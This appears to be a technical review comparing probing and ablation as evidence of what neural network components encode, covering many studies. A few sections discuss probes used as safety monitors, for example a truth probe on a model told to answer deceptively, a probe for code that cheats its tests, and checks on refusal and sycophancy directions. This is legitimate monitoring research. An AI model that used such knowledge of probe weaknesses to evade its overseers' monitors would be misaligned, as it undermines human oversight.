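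The team traced the circuit behind a rating from 1 to 5, then the circuit behind a yes-or-no verdict on the same items. The study calls the components in both circuits the Latent Evaluator and the others Task Formatters, which turn the judgement into the requested kind of answer. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 attention heads the team analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit, and 5 only to the verdict circuit. Ablating one of those nine should disturb ratings but not verdicts, so the head would not match the pattern expected of a component that judges, even though ratings depend on it.

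To test whether the evaluator holds the judgement, the team copied its activations from a prompt that leads to a five-star rating into a prompt that leads to "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed at least 99 per cent of verdicts on four of the five tasks and 66 per cent on the fifth. But across all five models, the transfer reversed at least half of the verdicts in only 8 of the 24 reported combinations of model and task. In Gemma-3-27B, it reversed 96.8 per cent of verdicts on sentence similarity and 0.7 per cent on whether one sentence follows from another.

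An eliminative reading would rule out the evaluator in most of these cases. Feldhus and colleagues had predicted that the transfer would do nothing if the later components did the judging, but they instead attribute the failures to the formatters not accepting the transferred pattern. They point out that the task on which Gemma-3-27B failed has three competing labels, and that moving the evaluator's activations along a single direction still shifts the output. But Qwen2.5-7B succeeded almost perfectly with the same three labels, and the team acknowledges that the evaluator's activations may depend on the format. The case for serial division is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and more tentative in the other models.

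### A matching component with another reader

A component can hold a feature in exactly the right form while the module that produces the behaviour gets its information elsewhere. This possibility is central to an objection to the structural similarity constraint, which Fink and colleagues used to favour the visual area V4 over V1 as the basis of colour experience.

In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024) accept that a close match is a useful hint, but argue that the rest of the brain may not use the structure of the best-matching area. For example, activity in V4 is more similar for red and orange than for red and blue. But later areas might pick out only the strongest signal and discard the rest, as one recent proposal about colour processing suggests. In all later processing, orange would then differ from red as much as it differs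 from blue, and the similarities in V4 could not explain why people report that red resembles orange. Paßler and Doerig therefore require that later processes use the structure of the activity, and that researchers consider what those processes use it for.

An example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea shows why a signal's use matters. A firefly's flash attracts mates, but it also indicates prey to a predator. Different readers can use one signal for different purposes, so examining the signal alone doesn't settle what it represents.

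In a language model, a component might hold the grammatical number of every subject for a module that chooses pronouns, while the module that chooses verbs reads another copy. A probe on the component would succeed, but ablating the component would leave subject-verb agreement intact. This null result supports the conclusion that the component does not carry number for agreement, but not that it does not carry number at all. Testing pronouns after the same ablation would show that the component carries number for choosing them. The leftover copy of number that Lasri and colleagues found in BERT's later layers may be unused, or it may be used for something that agreement tests do not involve.

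Path patching can help here because it targets one recipient at a time. If the pronoun module gets grammatical number from this component and the verb module gets it from another, the researcher can report both sources instead of looking for a single place where the network stores number.

### Restricting the claim to a context

The simplest repair is to narrow the claim from "module A carries number" to "module A carries number in short sentences". The ablation result fits the narrower claim, because accuracy falls to chance on short sentences and stays at 95 per cent on long ones.

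A researcher can find a suitable context for almost any component. Suppose an ablation disrupts ten answers out of 200 more or less at random. Those ten sentences will probably share something, perhaps a comma or a proper name, and the researcher could conclude that the component carries number in sentences with commas. The researcher therefore needs to identify the context using one set of sentences and test it on another.

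Exclusions need the same restriction, since ablating A and testing long sentences rules A out for long sentences only. To rule A out altogether, the researcher would have to test every context in which the network might handle number differently, and those contexts may be hard to guess. For example, Csordás and colleagues found networks with weights specific to particular combinations of commands in a simple artificial language, although the same rules governed all the combinations.

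### Applying the constraint to sets

The other repair is to let a set of components match a feature. Ablating A and B together reduces accuracy to chance on all sentences, so the pair has the right profile, although neither component does alone.

Without a further condition, sets match too easily. Removing the whole network, for example, also reduces agreement to chance everywhere. Testing other abilities would exclude the whole network, because removing it ruins them too, but would not exclude a set that contains A, B and a dozen idle neurons. A minimality condition excludes both by accepting a set only if no smaller set inside it also matches. The pair A and B passes, since removing only A leaves agreement above chance on long sentences, and removing only B leaves it above chance on short ones.

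Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, include a similar safeguard in their definition of when a classifier can be split into components. The recombined components must make nearly the same decisions as the original, especially on inputs close to the boundary between two classes. The components must also overlap by less than a set amount, and each must be appreciably smaller than the original network. These last two requirements prevent a copy of the entire network from counting as a component.

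A behaviour can have more than one minimal set of components, and the set depends on whether researchers ask which components they must remove to end the behaviour or which are enough to produce it. Asking both questions can distinguish arrangements that look the same when researchers ask only one. The table assumes that the rest of the network, such as the embedding layer, stays in place.

| Arrangement | Smallest sets whose removal ends the behaviour on all inputs | Smallest sets that can produce it on all inputs |
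|---|---|---|
| A handles short sentences, B handles long ones | A with B | A with B |
| A computes the feature, B applies it | A alone; B alone | A with B |
| A and B each do the whole job | A with B | A alone; B alone |

Ablating both components ends the behaviour whether they divide the labour or are redundant. Keeping only A distinguishes the two cases, because A then handles half of the sentences if the labour is divided and all of them if the components are redundant.

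When a set of components can carry a feature, ruling out any one component is much harder. The researcher has to show that the component belongs to no minimal set that matches the feature, and a null result from a single ablation cannot show that. As with compensation, any large network has too many sets to search exhaustively.

### How modular trained networks are

How often these problems arise depends on how trained networks are organised. Filan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, first examined structural modularity by sorting neurons into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Trained networks usually divided into such groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

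To test whether structure corresponds to function, Filan removed groups of neurons to measure their importance to the network's performance, and separately measured how consistently the neurons in a group responded to the same input features. Many groups, but not all, were more important and more consistent than random groups. Connections are thus a helpful guide to function, but not reliable enough to justify treating every group as a unit with a single role.

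Csordás and colleagues found functional specialisation even in image classifiers, which people often expect to rely on shared features. They trained masks on images from nine of ten classes and tested the resulting subnetworks on all ten. The subnetworks were much worse at recognising the missing class but only slightly worse at recognising the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, networks tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

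Lee and colleagues split language transformers and vision models into components and then recombined them. The recombined language models mostly kept the original decisions near class boundaries, but the vision models frequently did not. This suggests that eliminative arguments may be safer in language models. However, the components in that study specialise in particular output classes, and a classifier could divide neatly by class and still spread grammatical number over all of its components.

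Feldhus and colleagues tested modularity by zeroing the whole evaluator and asking the models factual questions. If the evaluator only judges, the models should keep most of their factual knowledge. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs in three trials. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine. Guessing among the four answers would score 25 per cent.

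| Model | Evaluator | Intact (%) | Evaluator zeroed (%) | Random components zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 | 48 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76 | 47 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 | 18 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 | 85 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 | 82 | 80.0 |

The study calls every model except Gemma-3-12B modular, because zeroing the evaluator harmed knowledge no more than zeroing random components did. This standard is lenient for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both lost about 30 percentage points. The random sets matched the evaluator in size and type but not in depth, so some may have included early MLPs that almost everything depends on. The three random trials on Qwen2.5-14B had a standard deviation of 31 points. Neither ablation did any harm in Gemma-3-27B, so the comparison shows little there. The best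 evidence of modularity is that the two larger models kept their knowledge when the evaluator was zeroed.

In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, zeroing only the evaluator's three attention heads reduced the clinical score from 79 to 63 per cent, while zeroing three random heads did not change it. Zeroing the evaluator's heads also reduced scores in abstract algebra and physics by similar amounts. This result cannot be compared directly with the other four models, because the evaluator includes only one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B and none in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B or Gemma-3-27B.

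If the feature is judgement, a strict matching constraint would exclude the three heads because they also affect answers to factual questions. But they may contribute to judgement on those questions too. Zeroing them did not affect how well the model completed factual statements when it had no candidate answers to choose from. This is consistent with the heads helping to compare options in multiple-choice questions, although zeroing them also did not affect performance on two sets of yes-or-no and true-or-false questions. The apparent mismatch could therefore arise because the profile for judgement is too narrow, rather than because the heads have two unrelated functions.

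### Mixture-of-experts models

Some networks are modular by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers each contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Lee and colleagues class such designs as structural decompositions, which give limited guarantees about function. An expert is a separate block of weights, but the design does not ensure that it performs a function a person would recognise.

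Ablating one expert is much like ablating module A. Suppose a layer sends each token to one of 64 experts, and each expert handles an equal share of the tokens. If ablating an expert reduces agreement accuracy on its tokens from 95 per cent to chance (50 per cent), overall accuracy falls by only 45/64, or about 0.7 percentage points. Ablating each expert separately could produce 64 results that look null, even if the layer as a whole is essential for agreement.

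The result of an ablation also depends on how the expert is removed. Setting its output to zero leaves its tokens with nothing from that layer's experts, or with less than usual if the router normally uses several. Barring the router from choosing the expert sends those tokens to the next choice, which may do the job almost as well. If rerouting has no effect, then, the model doesn't need the expert, but the expert may still be what normally does the work.

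These models do make it easier to restrict a claim to a context. The router's choice for every token is on record, so a researcher can measure the damage on only the tokens that an expert processed in the normal run. The normal run determines this set, so the researcher is not tempted to choose a context after seeing the ablation's result.

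## Studies that ran both methods on the same model

Several studies have run both probes and ablations on the same network. In most of them, how well a probe can read a feature poorly predicts how much damage ablating it does, so researchers can't simply use whichever method takes less effort. How much they can conclude from a disagreement depends on whether the ablation removed its target and whether another component could take over.

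### Selective units in image classifiers

Much of the early evidence concerns single units in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class, such as cats. It measures how well one component separates a class from the rest, which is similar to what a trained probe measures, but it requires no training.

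The team then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss rose. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In an 11-layer network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less, mainly in the early layers. Mutual information, which also captures a unit's information about several classes, predicted the rise no better.

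Setting a unit to zero removes what it holds, but the team did not ablate the selective units as a group, so other units may have compensated. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study that removed units cumulatively and found signs that selectivity is beneficial, perhaps because redundancy had hidden the benefit when units were ablated one at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls the benefit mild. It adds that ablating a unit after training shows only how a network performs without a unit it learned to use, not whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place.

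The replacement value mattered here too. Replacing a unit with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero, the opposite of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small. So neither value does less damage in every network.

Averaging accuracy over all classes can also hide the damage from an ablation. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit barely changes this average, but finds that it often seriously reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds greatly damaged the recognition of classes related to beds. The matching constraint predicts this pattern for a unit that carries information about beds.

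In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) probed and ablated the same groups of units in four classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they divided the units into four bands by selectivity for that class, then split each band into four by average activity, giving 16 groups of equal size. They trained a linear probe to recognise the class from each group, then zeroed each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

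The probes did best on the groups of units at both ends of the selectivity scale, where units respond either to the class or to everything else. Ablation did the most damage when it removed the group that was both most selective for the class and most active. Zeroing this group in one AlexNet layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Selectivity combined with activity therefore predicted damage better than selectivity alone. This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, several other groups also mattered.

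Part of this result probably follows from the method. A unit that responds to everything except bookcases already has fairly low activation on images of bookcases, so zeroing it changes little. The unit might still keep the network from misclassifying other objects as bookcases, but the damage score covered only images of the class itself. Zeroing a very active unit makes a large change whatever the unit does. Many groups of units also supported accurate probes, and the team ablated only one group at a time. The study is therefore good evidence that a high probe score does not identify the most important units, but weaker evidence that the network does not use the others.

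### Readability and damage in language models

Elazar and colleagues made the same comparison for the six grammatical properties they erased from BERT. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was below 0.1 in absolute value, with a p-value of 0.871. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The erasures also differed greatly in size.

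The two methods agreed better on whether each property mattered at all. Probes could read all six properties, and erasing four of them did more harm than deleting the same number of random directions. Erasing the other two, the starts and ends of phrases, did no more harm than random deletion when BERT could see the words. When the team masked the words, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random deletions lowered it to 57.3. The drop is small, but the null result for visible words may not hold for masked ones.

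*Probing via Prompting* found similarly mixed results in GPT-2. It identified the attention heads most essential for reading each of five properties, then removed the same number of heads for each. All five removals raised the model's loss more than removing random heads did, so both methods indicated that the model used something in those heads. But the properties with the highest probe accuracy were not the ones whose heads raised the loss most when removed. Jiang erased whole subspaces and found closer agreement, since most of the readable features also mattered to the model.

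A probe can also be perfectly accurate without showing which layer matters causally. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activations of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, scored 100 per cent in all 32 layers, although the causal effect centred on layer 5. A weaker probe, restricted to a single direction, also reached 100 per cent at layer 5, but it was informative throughout the first 16 layers, so it only narrowed the search to those layers.

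Some apparent disagreements between probing and ablation arise because the ablation leaves some of the information in place. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that deleting probe directions from a reasoning network had weak effects, or effects similar to deleting random directions. It concludes that the network does not especially depend on those directions. That conclusion is reasonable, but the network may still use the information along other directions.

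*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that ablating a truth signal in a language model left the model's behaviour unchanged. To check whether the ablation had removed the signal, the study ran new probes on the edited activations. They still scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in layer 24 after the deletion of two, four or eight directions, and about 0.6 in layer 32. The study therefore calls its null result uninterpretable and draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the signal.

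### A truth probe and the units behind it

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe whose direction affects behaviour and asked which of its parts are responsible. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements about subjects such as cities and chemical symbols, told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and recorded its layer 20 activation just before it answered. An existing truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

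To take the probe apart, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units. If unit *i* has activation *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, and *w* is the probe's direction, then the probe's score is roughly

*w*·*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ)

The team ranked the units by the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how closely a unit's direction lines up with the probe's. They also ranked them by a gradient-based estimate of how much a small change in *f*ᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 units were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

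The team then compared three sets of units of equal size. The shared set contained units near the top of both rankings, the probe-only set contained the units most closely aligned with the probe except for those near the top of the model's ranking, and the third set was random. Subtracting 16 shared units from the activation changed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for the probe-only set and 1 per cent for the random set. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

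On 800 of the statements, ablating the 16 shared units changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so the ablation reversed about 12 per cent of the "True" answers and 4 per cent of the "False" ones, a less extreme contrast than in the raw counts. The proportion of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the ablation did not make the model more honest.

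Ablating the probe-only set shifted the probe's score by 24 per cent, against 5 per cent for the shared set, but changed fewer than half as many answers. A unit can therefore contribute heavily to a probe's score but little to the model's answer, so researchers can't use the probe's weights alone to identify the units that matter to the answer.

Ablating the probe-only units still changed six times as many answers as ablating random ones, so the result does not show that the model's answers don't depend on them. A smaller effect was also likely from the start, because the team had excluded the units to which the answer seemed most sensitive. When they chose the units on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for the shared set and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only set.

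The next table compares other ways of choosing what to ablate, averaged over five runs. Each set has 16 units.

| Ablated | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| Units chosen by alignment with the probe and by activation | 17.6 |
| Shared units | 12.1 |
| Units most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Units to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4 |
| Random units | 0.8 |

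In the top row, the two methods agree, because the direction used to read truth also influences the answer. The second row shows that the probe can help find influential units if researchers also consider how active each unit is. A unit that aligns perfectly with a probe may contribute nothing to an answer while it is inactive. Hayne and colleagues found that activity mattered in image classifiers too.

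Ablating more units did not always change more answers. The proportion changed rose to 31 per cent with 96 shared units, then fell to 10 per cent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked units pushed the answer the other way. Testing only the full set would have led a researcher to underestimate the importance of the higher-ranked units.

Tiwari and colleagues did not train a new probe on the edited activations, so those activations may still have encoded whether the statement was true in a form a probe could read. They did check whether the autoencoder had captured the probe's signal. In a second experiment, they examined a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that cheats on its tests. Ablating the autoencoder's units barely affected that probe's reading of the original activations, but they drew no causal conclusion from this because the autoencoder had preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal.

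*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separates probe and behaviour more sharply by tracing which parts of Gemma-2-2B feed a probe and which feed the model's answer. For a probe about reasoning, ablating the parts that feed only the probe changed none of the top answers. Ablating the parts that feed only the answer changed 92 per cent of them and left the probe's score almost the same.

### Four properties of attention heads

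When a probe and an ablation both give positive results, researchers may conclude that they have found where a network stores an operation such as addition. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this inference on attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke separated four properties that a head might have:

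- **Selective necessity:** zeroing the head harms one kind of task more than the others.
- **Linear decodability:** a simple probe can read the task from the head's activation.
- **Ablation reversibility:** putting the head's original activation back repairs the damage in the same prompt.
- **Interventional generalisability:** moving the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the operation from the first one.

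Zeroing the five highest-ranked heads caused selective damage in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Probes on those heads identified the kind of task with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. Both methods therefore mostly linked these heads to the tasks, but individual heads had different combinations of the four properties.

One head in Qwen's first layer had the first three properties for clock times. Restoring its activation at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then moved its activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control in which both prompts asked for the same operation produced a rise of 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry the general context of the prompt rather than the operation.

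A Llama head involved in judging digits failed differently. Restoring it at the prompt's positions repaired all of the damage, but moving its activation to another prompt had almost no effect (0.001).

In Mistral, probe accuracy depended on what the probe had to identify. A probe on all five heads selected for comparisons recognised the kind of task with 91 per cent accuracy. Zeroing the highest-ranked head impaired comparisons, but a probe on that head alone identified the type of comparison requested, such as largest or smallest, only 4 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the five types would be more accurate, so the probe was probably poor, and its failure is weak evidence that the head lacks the information.

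The most important head for arithmetic in Qwen was necessary only while the model was producing its answer. Restoring it at the answer's positions repaired all of the damage, compared with 2 per cent at the prompt's positions. When Quirke counted exact answers, the head was no longer selective for arithmetic, since zeroing it lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in arithmetic and by up to 10 in the control tasks. Similarly, ablating judgement heads in Gemma-3-12B also harmed factual answers.

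Decoding a feature also did not make it possible to control the model's behaviour. In prompts such as (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, a probe could easily tell whether Qwen had to add or subtract, but adding the corresponding direction to the activations never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes success rates of up to 10.9 per cent.

None of the heads tested for transfer passed, but Quirke does not conclude that portable operations are absent. In Qwen, a direction already known to carry a task raised success from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The head transfers also had to override an explicit request, and the method may be too weak to do so. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task.

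Small details of an ablation can change which heads look important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two methods of ablating heads, applied at different points in the same layer. The two methods' damage scores were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The study also recommends measuring damage with log-probabilities, which Quirke used for the main screening, because a model can become much less confident without changing its answer.

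### Single and joint ablations

Quirke also ablated every combination of the five heads selected for each task. For Llama's judgements about digits, ablating the five heads separately caused damage totalling 0.63, while ablating them all together caused 0.55. This gives no sign that the five heads were compensating for one another. However, the selection relied on the damage from ablating each head alone, so self-repair could have prevented other relevant heads from being selected.

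*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied four heads in the first layer of a small transformer that had 84 per cent accuracy on the test task. Ablating the heads one at a time lowered accuracy to between 60 and 83 per cent, but ablating all four together lowered it to 15 per cent. Ablating four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy. The separate losses add up to about 37 percentage points, roughly half the joint loss of 69. Ablating one of the four heads alone lowered accuracy by only one point, so a single ablation would probably have ruled that head out. The study did not ablate only the other three together, so that head's share of the joint loss is unknown.

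Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers on subject-verb agreement, and probes read the subject's number with at least 99 per cent accuracy. In three of the models, blocking the attention link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The fourth model also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only under a joint ablation that blocked the link in both layers.

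In their bracket experiments, deleting eight directions that encode the distance between brackets lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while deleting eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But the network does seem to use the distance directions when it chooses where to attend. An attention head makes this choice by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. When the team removed the matching directions from these vectors, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes had read the output of the last layer, so the first ablation may have come too late to affect where the network attends.

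### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers of safety monitors sometimes test a probe's direction by steering the model along it. An independent researcher argued in a 2026 forum post that this test is not enough, because steering strongly along a direction can change behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction. The researcher proposed also projecting the direction out and checking whether the behaviour becomes less frequent.

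The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several open models. The researcher found a direction for each behaviour in two ways, by logistic regression and by taking the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. Steering worked in every case, but projecting out the direction worked only in some. For sycophancy in Llama-3, projecting out the difference between averages reduced the behaviour, while projecting out the logistic regression direction had no effect. For refusal in Gemma-2, projecting out the logistic regression direction worked, while projecting out the difference between averages increased refusals by 3 percentage points.

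The post attributes the Gemma-2 result to an unrelated property, such as formality, that differs between the two groups of prompts and distorts their averages. After the researcher removed the largest source of variation within the groups and recalculated the direction, projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. A null result for one direction is therefore weak evidence about the feature as a whole.

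These experiments are weaker evidence than the published papers because they come from one person's forum post and some of the reporting is inconsistent. For example, the researcher claims an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but the post's table shows 0.49 for one in Mistral. The proposed procedure sorted all 22 test cases correctly, but the researcher had set its threshold using the same cases.

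In the post, the researcher also overinterprets a failed check, concluding that no linear direction in the layer can suppress the behaviour although the procedure projects out only one. The researcher does not report training a new probe after the projection, and acknowledges that later layers might restore the signal.

### What survives from each study

The table's last column takes into account whether each ablation removed its target, whether other components could have compensated, and how widely the team measured the damage.

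| Study | Probe or readability | Ablation | Conclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Some units strongly favour one class | Removing them singly did no more damage than removing other units | Selectivity does not show how much a single unit matters to overall performance |
| Hayne and colleagues | Best for units selective for or against a class | Worst damage from units both selective for the class and active | Probe accuracy does not locate the most important units |
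| Elazar and colleagues | All six properties readable | Four erasures did more harm than random ones | The methods agree on four properties; BERT's final step does not need linearly readable phrase boundaries for visible words |
| *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Truth readable | No change in behaviour, but truth still readable | Nothing about use |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Truth readable along one direction | Removing the direction changed 18 per cent of answers; the best-aligned units changed 6 per cent | The direction matters, but its weights do not identify the units that matter most |
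| Quirke | Kind of task readable from selected heads | Selective damage in 13 of 18 cases | The heads contribute to the tasks, but may not carry a reusable operation |
| Sharma and colleagues, brackets | Distance readable | Little effect in the residual stream, a large effect in queries and keys | The null applies to one place in the network, not to the feature |
| Sharma and colleagues, agreement | Number readable | Accuracy fell to chance, in one model only after a joint ablation | The methods agree that the models use number |
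| Forum experiments on safety probes | Most directions detect the behaviour | Some directions had no effect where others for the same feature did | Provisionally, a null rules out a direction, not a feature |
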